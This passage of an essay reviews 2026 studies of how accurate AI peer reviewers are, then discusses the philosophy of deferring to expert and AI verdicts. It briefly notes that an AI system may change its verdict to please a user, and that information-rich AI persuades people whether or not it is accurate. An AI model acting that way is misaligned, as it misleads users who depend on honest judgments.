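*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of current AI critics. It used 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences from *Nature* and its sister journals, which had published the official human reviews. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the manuscripts as they stood before peer review. The models could open each paper's supplementary files and code, and could search the web except for the publisher's site. Each model could make at most five criticisms per paper.

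Forty-five scientists who worked in the papers' subfields spent 469 hours rating the human and AI criticisms one at a time, in three steps:

1. **Correctness.** Does the problem really exist in the paper, and is the criticism clear? If not, the rating stops here.
2. **Significance.** Would dealing with the problem meaningfully improve the paper (2 points), is it a marginal matter such as a typo (1), or should the reviewer have left it out (0)? A score of 0 also ends the rating.
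3. **Evidence.** Has the reviewer given enough evidence to support the point?

Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it is correct, scores 2 for significance and has enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper for comparison.

| Reviewer | Correct (%) | Average significance of correct points (0–2) | Enough evidence (%) | Fully positive (%) |
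|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3 | 1.39 | 92.2 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2 | 1.61 | 97.1 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7 | 1.53 | 96.5 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9 | 1.56 | 89.5 | 50.2 |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1 | 1.30 | 89.7 | 36.2 |

GPT-5.2 scored higher than the top-rated human reviewer on the combined measure because its correct criticisms were more often important, even though it was wrong or unclear more often (14 per cent of the time against 8). The other two models' leads over the top-rated human were small enough to be due to chance.

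The limit of five criticisms probably helped the AI reviewers, because a reviewer who can make only five points will tend to drop the small ones. Human reviewers made about nine criticisms each, and their small corrections lowered their average even when the author was glad to have them. The scientists gave full marks 544 times to criticisms by the top-rated humans and 259 times to GPT-5.2's. An author would therefore have learned more from the best human review, but would have had to read more.

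Experts also sometimes disagree about whether a criticism is correct. Two scientists rated the same 908 criticisms independently and agreed about correctness 86 per cent of the time. Because they rated most criticisms correct, they would have agreed about 80 per cent of the time by chance, according to the more cautious of the two measures Kim and colleagues report. They gave the same significance rating only 60 per cent of the time. The averages in the table are still informative, but one expert's rejection of a particular AI criticism doesn't prove that the criticism is wrong.

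### What AI reviewers tend to get wrong

The scientists also commented on the AI reviews, and Kim and colleagues sorted 260 of their complaints into 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common, with 54 complaints, was not knowing what a field regards as normal. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to release them. An outsider might think this is a bad custom, but the authors could do little about it, and an editor who simply accepted the objection would have thought the paper unusually secretive.

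Another 46 complaints were about harsh or unrealistic demands, such as treating a minor limitation as a serious fault. In both groups, the facts were usually right but the severity was wrong. This kind of mistake is hard for a layperson to catch, because checking the facts only confirms them.

In 37 cases, an AI reviewer reported that something was missing when it was there. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air pollution for ignoring a known bias in climate models, which tend to underestimate fine particles in heavily polluted regions. The paper included a procedure and an equation for correcting this bias. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers lose such details when they have too many files to hold at once and must summarise them. An author can refute this sort of criticism by pointing to the relevant page.

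The scientists praised AI reviewers most often for statistical and methodological rigour (45 comments) and for reading the authors' code (28). In a paper on simulating solids, GPT-5.2 flagged that the main formula and the published algorithm didn't clearly match, so readers couldn't tell which version the authors had run. The expert was impressed and admitted to not regularly checking code because it takes so long.

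### Do AI critics all make the same points?

Kim and colleagues used an AI model, which they had tested against human judgments, to compare every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. About 21 per cent of the pairs of criticisms were the same criticism of the same thing when both reviewers were AI systems, compared with about 3 per cent when both were human.

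These percentages depend on the length of the reviews. If two reviews made the same four distinct criticisms, only 4 of the 16 possible pairs of criticisms would match, or 25 per cent. AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms, so 21 per cent is close to the maximum. Human reviews were about twice as long, so their maximum is about 11 per cent. Adjusted for length, the gap is smaller than sevenfold, but the AI reviewers still came much closer to repeating one another. An author who gets the same objection from three AI systems learns little more than from one, since similar critics tend to share mistakes.

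AI and human reviewers complemented each other better. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review. These were somewhat less important, but 82 per cent were correct, about the same share as for the other AI criticisms. The three AI reviewers together commented on 83 per cent of the things that human reviewers had criticised, but made only 46 per cent of the human reviewers' criticisms.

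### How many planted errors do they find?

Expert ratings can't show how many defects a critic missed, because nobody has a complete list of them. Several groups have therefore planted errors in papers and checked whether AI reviews caught them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) tests the system that reviewed every paper for AAAI-26, a large AI conference. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) uses 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The most recent test, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), uses 357 errors planted in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning.

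| Study | Papers | Best system | Errors it found (%) | Errors found by all systems pooled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | Artificial intelligence | AAAI-26 system | 64 | – |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight fields | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 72 | 83 |
| Litvak | Psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71 | 93 |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | Skepthical | 71 | – |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 81 | – |

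OpenAIReview is an open-source program that has a model read a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, combines models from three companies with computer algebra, code and a step that fetches the cited papers.

The best systems find roughly seven or eight planted errors in ten, but an ordinary user may get much worse results. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models a one-sentence request for a referee report. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 61 per cent of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12. With 978 lines of detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 stayed at 61 per cent, but Claude rose to 53 and Gemini to 37. When Claude had tools, it wrote and ran 21 substantial programs to check the papers' numbers under the detailed instructions, but none under the short request, with the same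 tools available. If an AI given only a one-sentence request reports no errors, that is therefore weak evidence that a paper is sound.

The clearest blind spot appears in Litvak's results. Of the 100 errors, seven were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something the paper needed. From one paper he removed the authors' disclosures about registering their plans in advance and their statement that they had reported every measure they took. Without these, a careful reader would wonder whether the authors had tried many analyses and reported the ones that worked, but no system raised this concern. An altered number usually conflicts with something else in the paper, but to notice a missing sentence, a critic has to know what ought to be there. AI reviewers can overlook real gaps like these and also report gaps that don't exist, as they did many times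 in Kim and colleagues' study.

Pooling helped a great deal in Litvak's test and in Nguyen and colleagues' test, which seems to conflict with the heavy overlap that Kim and colleagues found. The length of the reviews may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues asked for at most five criticisms, and the models largely agreed about which five mattered most. In the other two tests the best systems made dozens of comments, and different models probably agree less about the lower-priority ones. Pooling also combines every model's false alarms, which neither test counted. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on ten papers and caught 71 planted errors, but nobody checked the comments about anything else.

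Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. AI models wrote most of them and may tend to produce mistakes that other AI models detect easily. Litvak wrote his with Claude, and they may instead be harder to detect than natural errors, because he replaced his first set with subtler ones after it proved too easy. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be real errors, 2 not to be errors and 5 to be ambiguous.

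### False alarms on papers without planted errors

Zubeldia and colleagues also gave each system clean copies of the 30 papers. Their "false-positive rate" is the share of a system's objections to clean papers that were clearly false, which is different from the false-alarm rate. On the astrophysics papers, every system except two small specialised models had a rate below 9 per cent. On the machine-learning papers, most of the main systems stayed below 10 per cent, but single models with the detailed instructions ranged from 11.5 to 22.7 per cent.

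These figures are probably too favourable. An AI model first set aside objections that were tentative or open to interpretation. AI judges or automatic checks then ruled on the rest, and "ambiguous" rulings didn't count as false. In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists judged every criticism and found 14 to 18 per cent of the AI criticisms incorrect or unclear, though that study used older models and different papers.

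An AI reviewer can object to every paper even if few of its objections are false. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only 3 per cent were clearly false. "Clean" means only that nobody had planted an error, so many of these objections may have been right. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 made about 16 comments per paper on papers that the research community had rated highly and about 22 on those it had rated poorly. This difference let them pick out the weaker of two papers 83 per cent of the time, but an author who receives 16 comments has no reason to conclude that the paper is bad.

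An AI system can also grade a paper well without criticising it well. Georgantas (2026) tested his own product in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* and found that it scored an accepted conference paper higher than a rejected one in about 82 per cent of pairs. An author can't tell from that result which of the accompanying criticisms to believe.

Developers can reduce unsupported criticism by having a system check its own objections. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, treat missed weaknesses and unsupported criticism as separate risks. Their system tests each existing objection against specific passages of the paper under review before it looks for new ones. This cut major unsupported criticism from 15.5 to 8.1 per cent, while major omissions stayed within a limit they had set in advance.

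### Telling a sound experiment from a flawed one

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can spot flaws in a plan before there are any results to check. They used 1,858 pairs of descriptions of machine-learning experiments. One description in each pair was of a real experiment from a published paper. The other was the same description with about 2 per cent of the text altered to introduce a flaw, such as giving one method more tuning than its rival. Models got credit only if they chose the sounder design in both orders of presentation, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

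Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 78 per cent. Claude Fable 5 scored about the same, with Opus 5's answers used for the 8 per cent of pairs on which Fable 5 declined to answer in at least one order. The older Opus 4.6 scored 43 per cent, or 66 per cent if each order is counted separately. In one pair, a model called the exclusion of certain failures a red flag when it read the designs in one order, and praised the same exclusion when it read them in the other.

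The task was easier when the models could compare two designs. When they scored each design separately, Opus 5 gave the sound one the higher score in 69 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. Separate scoring is closer to what happens when someone asks an AI system about a single plan. The models often chose the flawed design because it was more specific, disclosed its procedure more openly or followed common practice, even when that detail or practice was the flaw. People can also mistake a confident, detailed plan for a careful one.

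The scores somewhat understate the models' ability. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that were easy for a panel of models, and they estimate, based on checks by people with graduate training, that 14 per cent of the remaining pairs were invalid or debatable. Models also did better on the hard pairs when they were told that one design contained a flaw. So a user may get more from asking a model to "find the most serious flaw" than from asking "is this sound?", though with more false alarms when there is no flaw.

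### What authors liked and what was correct

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers have often evaluated AI reviewers on fluency, resemblance to human reviews or general helpfulness rather than accuracy. In one test it describes, automated reviewers responded no differently to edits that damaged a paper's reasoning than to superficial ones, a failure that measuring fluency could miss.

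The largest set of opinions on AI reviews comes from the AAAI-26 pilot. The conference gave an AI review, labelled as such, to all 22,977 papers that entered full review, for less than $1 each. Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and members of the reviewing committee, who rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, including identifying technical errors (by 0.67) and raising new points (by 0.61). They also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (0.38) and to contain technical errors (0.22).

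About 54 per cent of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20 per cent didn't. But only 14 per cent of the committee members reported that an AI review had changed their assessment of the paper, and 49 per cent thought it had overlooked something a human would have caught. The survey was voluntary, and authors were more enthusiastic than committee members. Authors liked that the reviews pointed out technical errors, but nobody checked whether those errors were real. The evidence for accuracy comes from a separate test with planted errors, in which the system found 64 per cent of them, compared with 43 per cent for the same model with a single prompt.

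User votes on AI comments were similarly mixed. Nguyen and colleagues made OpenAIReview available online with Claude Opus 4.6, and users voted on 690 of its 27,587 comments, liking 407 and disliking 283. An AI model then classified 38.5 per cent of the disliked comments as false alarms, 17.3 per cent as trivial and 22.3 per cent as correct points the author had dismissed. If that classification is roughly right, dislikes are a poor measure of error. Likes may be no better a measure of correctness, since an author can like a mistaken suggestion that is polite and easy to follow.

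*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) has the strongest experimental design, and in it AI criticised the work of peer reviewers. The researchers randomly selected about half of the reviews for the ICLR 2025 conference. A system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 read each selected review and privately suggested how the reviewer could make vague comments more specific, correct misreadings or remove rude remarks.

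Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27 per cent revised their reviews, compared with 9 per cent in the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, though these cases came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Authors also wrote longer replies, but the acceptance rate hardly changed.

This is good evidence that AI feedback can make criticism clearer and easier to act on, but Thakkar and colleagues didn't measure whether the criticism became more accurate. Their system rarely corrected reviewers' misreadings, because it could do so only when it was certain and could quote the passage the reviewer had missed. Specific criticism is still easier to check, so the revisions may have helped authors find the mistakes that remained in the reviews.

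### Have researchers measured newer models?

Models change faster than researchers can organise hundreds of hours of expert rating. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study rated GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The tests with planted errors go up to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8, and *Tampered ML* goes up to Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. None of these studies tested the flagship models of late 2026.

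To keep up with new models, Kim and colleagues built an automatic version of their study, in which an AI judge replaces the scientists. On this test, GPT-5.4 made fewer bad criticisms than GPT-5.2 but also found fewer of the good points that human reviewers had made, and Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well as Opus 4.5. However, the judge is more lenient than the scientists were, and by different amounts for different models, so it may not rank the models correctly. It rated 89 per cent of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, compared with 60 per cent for the scientists on nearly the same papers. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the figures were 53 per cent and 50 per cent.

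Newer models are clearly better at choosing between two designs, as the rise from 43 to 78 per cent in *Tampered ML* shows. The trend is less certain for reviews of whole papers. GPT-5.5 found more of Litvak's errors than GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 where the older Opus 4.6 had found 59, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A layperson therefore can't assume that a newer system has a better record as a critic.

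### The best and worst supported kinds of AI criticism

The evidence is strongest for criticism that identifies a specific inconsistency, such as an abstract that doesn't match the results, a wrong calculation or code that doesn't do what the paper describes. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 80 per cent of Zubeldia and colleagues' numerical errors in astrophysics and 91 per cent in machine learning. Across the leading systems, only 3 per cent of objections on general matters such as internal consistency were clearly false. The recipient can usually check these criticisms by comparing two passages or running the code.

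The evidence on mathematical criticism is mixed. GPT-5.5 found 76 and 91 per cent of the planted mathematical errors in the two fields, but Nguyen and colleagues' best system found only 47 per cent of small changes to formulas and numbers. When leading systems objected to the mathematics in Zubeldia and colleagues' clean papers, 30 per cent of the objections were clearly false in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning. Those rulings came from Skepthical's own mathematics checker, which may have made mistakes, but they are still a strong warning. The amateur should check any step that an AI system reports as invalid, and withdraw the proof only after confirming the error.

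How reliably an AI system criticises citations depends on whether it opens the cited work. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 found 18 per cent of the planted citation errors from memory, while Skepthical, which had to read the cited papers, found 47 per cent. In machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better, GPT-5.5 found 58 per cent from memory.

AI systems have been least reliable at judging how much a defect matters, whether work is new and what a field considers acceptable. In Biswas and colleagues' test, the system's final review caught 45 per cent of errors concerning a paper's significance, the lowest rate for any type of error. An earlier stage had found 53 per cent, but the system lost some when it compiled the final review. In the survey's written comments, the most common complaint was also that AI judged novelty and importance poorly. Human reviewers wrote 39 per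 cent of all the comments that Nguyen and colleagues collected from people and AI systems, but 80 per cent of those about novelty and other questions concerning a paper as a whole.

All these figures come from code and research papers, where experts largely agree on what counts as an error. None of the studies measured how often AI systems are right when they criticise a novel, a business or a career plan. The nurse who wants to become a statistician can trust an AI system's arithmetic about her fees and lost wages after a quick check. If it tells her that the whole plan is a mistake, it is judging how much each drawback matters, which is what AI reviewers of scientific papers do worst.

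## Should a better reasoner's verdict replace your own reasons?

Even if you know how often a critic is right, you still have to decide what to do with your own reasons. The amateur thinks the swap of limits on page four is valid because the quantities there only increase. The mathematician, who is right about such steps far more often, thinks it is invalid. On the pre-emption view, the amateur should set aside the argument about increasing quantities and accept the mathematician's verdict. On the total evidence view, the amateur should treat the verdict as strong evidence and weigh it together with that argument.

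### The argument from track records

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea of pre-emption to explain political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey quotes Zagzebski's definition of a pre-emptive reason as "a reason that replaces other reasons the subject has". For example, drivers who stop at a red light because the law requires it don't weigh their hurry against the likely fine. They still know they are in a hurry, but that no longer counts as a reason to keep driving. Arnon Keren has defended a related view, that trusting people partly means ceasing to guard against their being wrong.

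Zagzebski thinks you may treat someone as an authority if you conscientiously judge that believing what they believe is more likely to lead you to the truth than working it out yourself, or more likely to give you a belief that survives your own careful reflection.

Raz's argument for pre-emption runs as follows:

1. On questions of a certain kind, the authority is right more often than you are.
2. If you weigh the authority's verdict against your own reasons, you will sometimes go against it.
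3. When you go with the authority, you make mistakes as often as the authority does. When you go against it, you make them more often.
4. So weighing leaves you less accurate than the authority, and you can match its accuracy only by following it every time.
5. You should therefore let its verdict replace your own reasons.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red the rest. People who try to predict the next flash choose green about 75 per cent of the time, whereas rats always choose green. The rats are right 75 per cent of the time and the people only about 62 per cent (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

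Lackey objects that the last step doesn't follow from the fourth. You could keep your own reasons but give the authority's verdict so much weight that it always wins, and you would be right exactly as often as if you had replaced them. She also argues that following an authority except when you know, or are certain, that it is wrong would be a better policy than following it every time.

### An authority who is right nine times in ten

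A numerical example makes the dispute easier to judge. Suppose the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely beforehand. The authority is right 90 per cent of the time, you are right 70 per cent, and your errors are independent of the authority's.

In 100 such questions, you and the authority will disagree on 34. The authority will be right on 27 of those (0.9 × 0.3) and you on 7 (0.1 × 0.7), so the authority is right in 79 per cent of disagreements. You will agree on the other 66 and both be right on 63 of them, or about 95 per cent.

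| | Share of questions | Confidence in the authority's answer if you ignore your own view | Confidence if you weigh both |
|---|---|---|---|
| You agree | 66% | 90% | 95% |
| You disagree | 34% | 90% | 79% |

Your own view should affect how confident you are, but never which answer you accept. Someone who correctly weighs their own view against the authority's still gives the authority's answer every time, so they are right 90 per cent of the time, as they would be if they ignored their own view. The difference matters when a decision depends on how sure you are. Suppose an authority objects to a paper whose author would withdraw it only if at least 85 per cent sure of a flaw. On the pre-emption view, the author should withdraw it. On the total evidence view, an author who had judged the paper sound should keep it and look further, because that judgment lowers their confidence in the flaw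 to below 85 per cent.

The example also shows how much accuracy people lose by weighing badly. If you stick with your own answer in half of the disagreements, your accuracy falls from 90 to 80 per cent. You are usually wrong 30 per cent of the time, but when you disagree with this authority you are wrong 79 per cent of the time. Raz therefore understates the risk when he says that your rate of mistakes stays the same when you go against the authority.

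Lackey's policy of making exceptions can improve on the authority's record. Suppose the authority is right 90 per cent of the time on every kind of question, but you can answer one question in ten with 99 per cent accuracy, perhaps because it takes only a line of arithmetic. If you trust yourself on those questions and the authority on the rest, your overall accuracy rises to 90.9 per cent. But if you feel certain about those questions and are right about only 80 per cent of them, it falls to 89 per cent.

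In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel argues against Lackey that laypeople are often certain of things that are false, and that their certainty that an expert is wrong often comes from not knowing the subject. He adds that an expert's disagreement usually undermines a layperson's claim to know. This is a good reply when certainty is just a feeling, but it is much weaker when the layperson can check the claim, as with Cole's factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1, because a multiplication that comes out right is better evidence than almost any expert's word.

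### When the authority has already considered your reasons

The calculation assumed that your errors were independent of the authority's. In *Epistemic Authority*, Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann give a different argument for pre-emption, based on the fact that experts have usually already seen a layperson's evidence. They argue that learning what an authority believes also gives you reason to think the belief comes from a better evaluation of your own evidence. The authority's verdict is then an undercutting defeater for that evidence.

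Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, gives the example of Sara, a pupil whose teacher tells her that Einstein found there isn't always a definite answer to whether two events are simultaneous. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein had the same kind of experience and took it into account. If Sara adds hers to his verdict, she counts it twice, and her confidence will end up slightly different from his. Since he is much better at weighing this evidence, she should expect any such difference to be a mistake, so she should leave her own experience out.

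The argument applies only when Sara has no reason to believe any of the following:

- that she has evidence in Einstein's field that he lacks;
- that he relied on considerations outside his field;
- that the evidence allows more than one rational answer.

A common objection to pre-emption is that authorities may miss reasons a layperson has. These limits answer that objection, because on Grundmann's version those reasons still count.

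Suppose the authority's verdict in the numerical example already reflects everything behind your opinion, so that you would be as likely to disagree with a right verdict as with a wrong one. The chance that the authority is right is then 90 per cent whether you agree or not, so the two views coincide.

However, people who share evidence can make different mistakes. In Frances's case of the gifted friend who adds up a list of numbers, the other 192 people saw the same numbers as he did, and their answers were still strong evidence that he had made a mistake. Grundmann compares a layperson's reasons to the look of an object under red light. He argues that however vividly red the object looks, its look can't count against the report that the light is red. But white, yellow and red things all look red under red light because they all reflect it, so their appearance can't show which of them are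 really red. An amateur's calculation, by contrast, is more likely to conflict with the mathematician's if the mathematician has made a mistake, so it keeps some weight even though both worked from the same numbers.

That weight shrinks if the mathematician examines the amateur's argument and still rejects it, so it helps to tell a critic exactly why you disagree. If the mathematician replies that the quantities on page four increase in m but not in n, they have already taken the amateur's argument into account.

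### Deferring to information and deferring to reasoning

An adviser can be better than you because she knows more or because she reasons better from what she knows. The philosopher Ned Hall calls the first kind of adviser a "database expert" and the second an "analyst expert". Elga (2006) uses this distinction in *Reflection and Disagreement* to explain how to defer to someone who lacks something you know.

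Let H be a claim such as "it will rain tomorrow", P your probabilities and P′ your adviser's. You treat her as what Elga calls an expert, deferring to both her information and her reasoning, if

P(H | she has P′) = P′(H)

If her probability of rain is 60 per cent, so is yours. Now suppose that you have been secretly seeding the clouds, and that she puts the chance of rain at 5 per cent because she doesn't know. You shouldn't adopt her figure, but you can still defer to her reasoning by asking what she would think if she knew. Elga calls this treating her as a guru:

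P(H | she has P′) = P′(H | X)

Here X is your extra information. If she thinks seeding brings rain on 60 per cent of days like this one, your probability should be 60 per cent.

Private information should overturn an authority's verdict only if it makes the verdict more likely wrong than right. If the authority is right 90 per cent of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of its verdict, so your information must be more than nine times as likely if the verdict is wrong as if it is right. The authority must also not have used that information already. On page seven of the amateur's proof, the AI system warns that the theorem may fail at x = 1 because f and g might not be continuous. The amateur knows that both are polynomials, which are always continuous. This settles the matter in the theorem's favour by the critic's own reasoning, although the amateur must still fill a gap in the proof.

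When an AI critic lacks relevant information, the user can supply it and ask again. This may often be the right response, because the most common weakness Kim and colleagues found in AI reviewers was not knowing what a field regards as normal. Asking again is safer in a new conversation, without indicating which answer the user wants, because the system may otherwise change its verdict to please them.

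Elga thinks total deference is reasonable only in highly idealised cases. If your forecaster announced that it would rain aubergines, you would conclude that she was crazy. You should also never be completely certain of your own ability to pick good advisers.

### Absurd verdicts and bad communities

Critics of pre-emption think absurd verdicts are its most embarrassing problem. Suppose your doctor prescribes a lifelong course of 4,000 pills every hour. Zagzebski says you can then stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey asks how you could tell that the advice was absurd if your own medical beliefs no longer counted. She also points out that someone who follows authorities except when they seem crazy is still weighing evidence.

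Grundmann agrees with Lackey that Zagzebski can't exclude your own reasons and also let you use them to reject an absurd verdict. He says excluded reasons stay in your mind and can still make a verdict *seem* absurd, but you need reasons from outside the expert's field to reject it rationally. If a doctor prescribed 40,000 pills an hour, you would know without medical training that nobody could swallow that many.

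He also denies that seeming absurd is a good sign that a claim is false. If you add 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the equator and lift it evenly, it will stand 1.9 metres off the ground (12 ÷ 2π, whatever the size of the planet). Most people guess almost nothing. Someone who dismissed every criticism that sounded absurd would dismiss a correction of that guess. Still, an impression of absurdity should count to the extent that such impressions have proved reliable on similar questions, which is a lot for pills and very little for ropes around planets.

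Lackey's entrenchment objection concerns people who have trusted the wrong authorities all their lives. A woman raised among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that her community's teachings will survive her reflection better than anything she works out alone. She will be right, because the community taught her how to reflect. On Zagzebski's account, her beliefs are then rational, and evidence against them gives her no reason to revise them because the community's teachings have replaced her own reasons.

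Constantin and Grundmann's version avoids the worst of this because it requires good reason to think the source is an expert. But an insular community can still supply misleading evidence of expertise, such as its own schools and prizes. The total evidence view doesn't fully solve the problem either, since the same upbringing determines what evidence the woman has and how she weighs it. Its advantage is that contrary evidence can add up, so a person can leave such a community after many small doubts, none of which would have been enough alone.

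In later work, Lackey considered experts who abuse their position, such as a gynaecologist who tells a patient that an assault is standard practice. Hexsel replies that pre-emption applies only to what an authority really believes, and this doctor is lying. That is correct, but the patient first has to suspect the lie, and she may do so partly because of her own idea of what doctors normally do. A defender of pre-emption therefore has to let her rely on that idea when judging whether the doctor is lying.

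Authorities also contradict one another. Lackey argues that pre-emption then gives no guidance, because nobody can weigh two reasons that each exclude all others. The amateur can still do better than suspend judgment about page four, where the two critics disagree. Given their error rates, the chance that it contains an invalid step is about 26 per cent.

### Understanding, and experts as advisers

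Christoph Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), argues that pre-emption goes especially wrong when the layperson and the authority already agree, perhaps even for the same reasons. Suppose a student believes a theorem because she has followed its proof, and then learns that her professor believes it too. If the professor's word replaces her reasons, she still believes the theorem, but only because the professor does, which is a worse basis than the proof. Katherine Dormandy similarly objects that pre-emption cuts beliefs off from the reasons that support them.

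Defenders can answer that the student may still study the proof, provided she doesn't use it to decide how confident to be. This lets her understand the proof, but the restriction seems pointless because following a valid proof is evidence that the theorem is true. In the numerical example, agreement raised the probability from 90 to 95 per cent.

Lackey proposes instead that we always treat experts as advisers. An expert witness, for example, gives jurors evidence to weigh with everything else they have heard. She compares such experts to personal trainers rather than oracles. A good adviser explains her reasons, listens and answers questions. In one of Lackey's cases, an oncologist who knows only that a competent colleague diagnosed pancreatic cancer tells the patient he has it. The diagnosis is correct, but Lackey thinks the oncologist shouldn't have asserted it, because she couldn't have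 answered any questions about it.

Lackey argues that even a complete novice, who may seem to have nothing to weigh an expert's advice against, may have plenty of evidence that the expert is reliable. The expert's word can carry so much weight that the novice is almost bound to accept it, which an onlooker might mistake for blind trust.

The adviser model suits constructive criticism, because someone who has to repair a proof needs more than a verdict. But Lackey also claims that when experts disagree and you can't tell who is more reliable, you can still tell who explains things more clearly or listens better. These qualities help people learn, but they are poor evidence of who is right. In the persuasion experiments, AI systems that gave people plenty of information persuaded them whether or not the information was accurate.

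### Lange's conditions for deferring to AI

Lange thinks the usual objections to pre-emption become more serious for AI systems that are more reliable than their users in some domain. An impressive record can lead users to assume that a system has already considered their reasons. The system may also influence what they read, and therefore what they can check its answers against. And if it gives only an answer, users who abandon their own reasons are left with none. This last objection applies less to systems that explain their criticisms, although the explanation may not reflect how the system reached its verdict.

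He proposes that a user should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- **Domain mismatch.** The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system. An AI system tested on research papers may have no record on career plans.
- **Undermined reliability.** There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, such as a high rate of false objections to mathematics.
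- **Conflicting authority.** A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees, as the mathematician does about page four.
- **Novel evidence.** The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider, such as the fact that f and g are polynomials.

Lange calls this a total evidence view, but it is closer to Grundmann's limited pre-emption than the name suggests. Both philosophers let unshared evidence count, restrict deference to the authority's domain, and have the layperson defer when no exception applies. On a strict total evidence view, the amateur's own judgment would still lower their confidence in the verdict, as it did from 90 to 79 per cent. The four conditions are better understood as a practical test of when weighing one's own reasons is worthwhile.

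The conditions also cover when to stop deferring, but not what to believe next. A conflict between two authorities doesn't make both worthless, and a biased system can still be informative if you know the direction of its biases. Lange (2026), in *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*, partly fills this gap by weighting an AI system's output in proportion to the system's demonstrated reliability. He thinks full pre-emption would be especially harmful in therapy, which is supposed to develop a patient's self-knowledge and critical reflection. He leaves open whether people can keep their deference at the right level over months of conversation with a system that seems human.

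### How well do people weigh AI advice?

The total evidence view describes what a good reasoner would do with an authority's verdict. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides evidence about what people actually do. It pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output.

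On average, combinations of people and AI systems did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI system was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the system alone.

Two tasks from one study illustrate the pattern. The AI system was equally accurate in both, and the participants came from the same pool. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

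| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust themselves. Those who classified birds must have had some of this ability, because they were right 90 per cent of the time, and always following a single source would have made them right only 81 or 73 per cent of the time. Those who judged hotel reviews would have done better to always accept the AI system's answer, as Raz would have predicted.

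The results therefore give some reason not to recommend weighing to people who are much less capable than their adviser. They don't refute the total evidence view, because the participants may have given their own opinions too much weight. They also fit Lange's rule of deferring by default. But his exception for novel evidence requires users to judge whether they have noticed something the system missed, and people who are bad at a task may also be bad at judging that.

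Neither explanations nor information about the system's confidence made a significant difference to how well human-AI combinations did, which gives little support to Lackey's adviser model. Most of these explanations came from older, narrower systems, though, and a chatbot that answers questions may explain itself better. But participants in Recchia and colleagues' study could question GPT-3.5 as much as they liked, and they still did no better than if they had accepted its answers.

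Results varied widely between experiments, and most of the tasks required a choice from fixed options. On tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, combinations beat the better of the two by 0.19 standard deviations. That advantage could be due to chance, but it was significantly better than the result for decisions. Revising a manuscript in response to criticism partly resembles both kinds of task.

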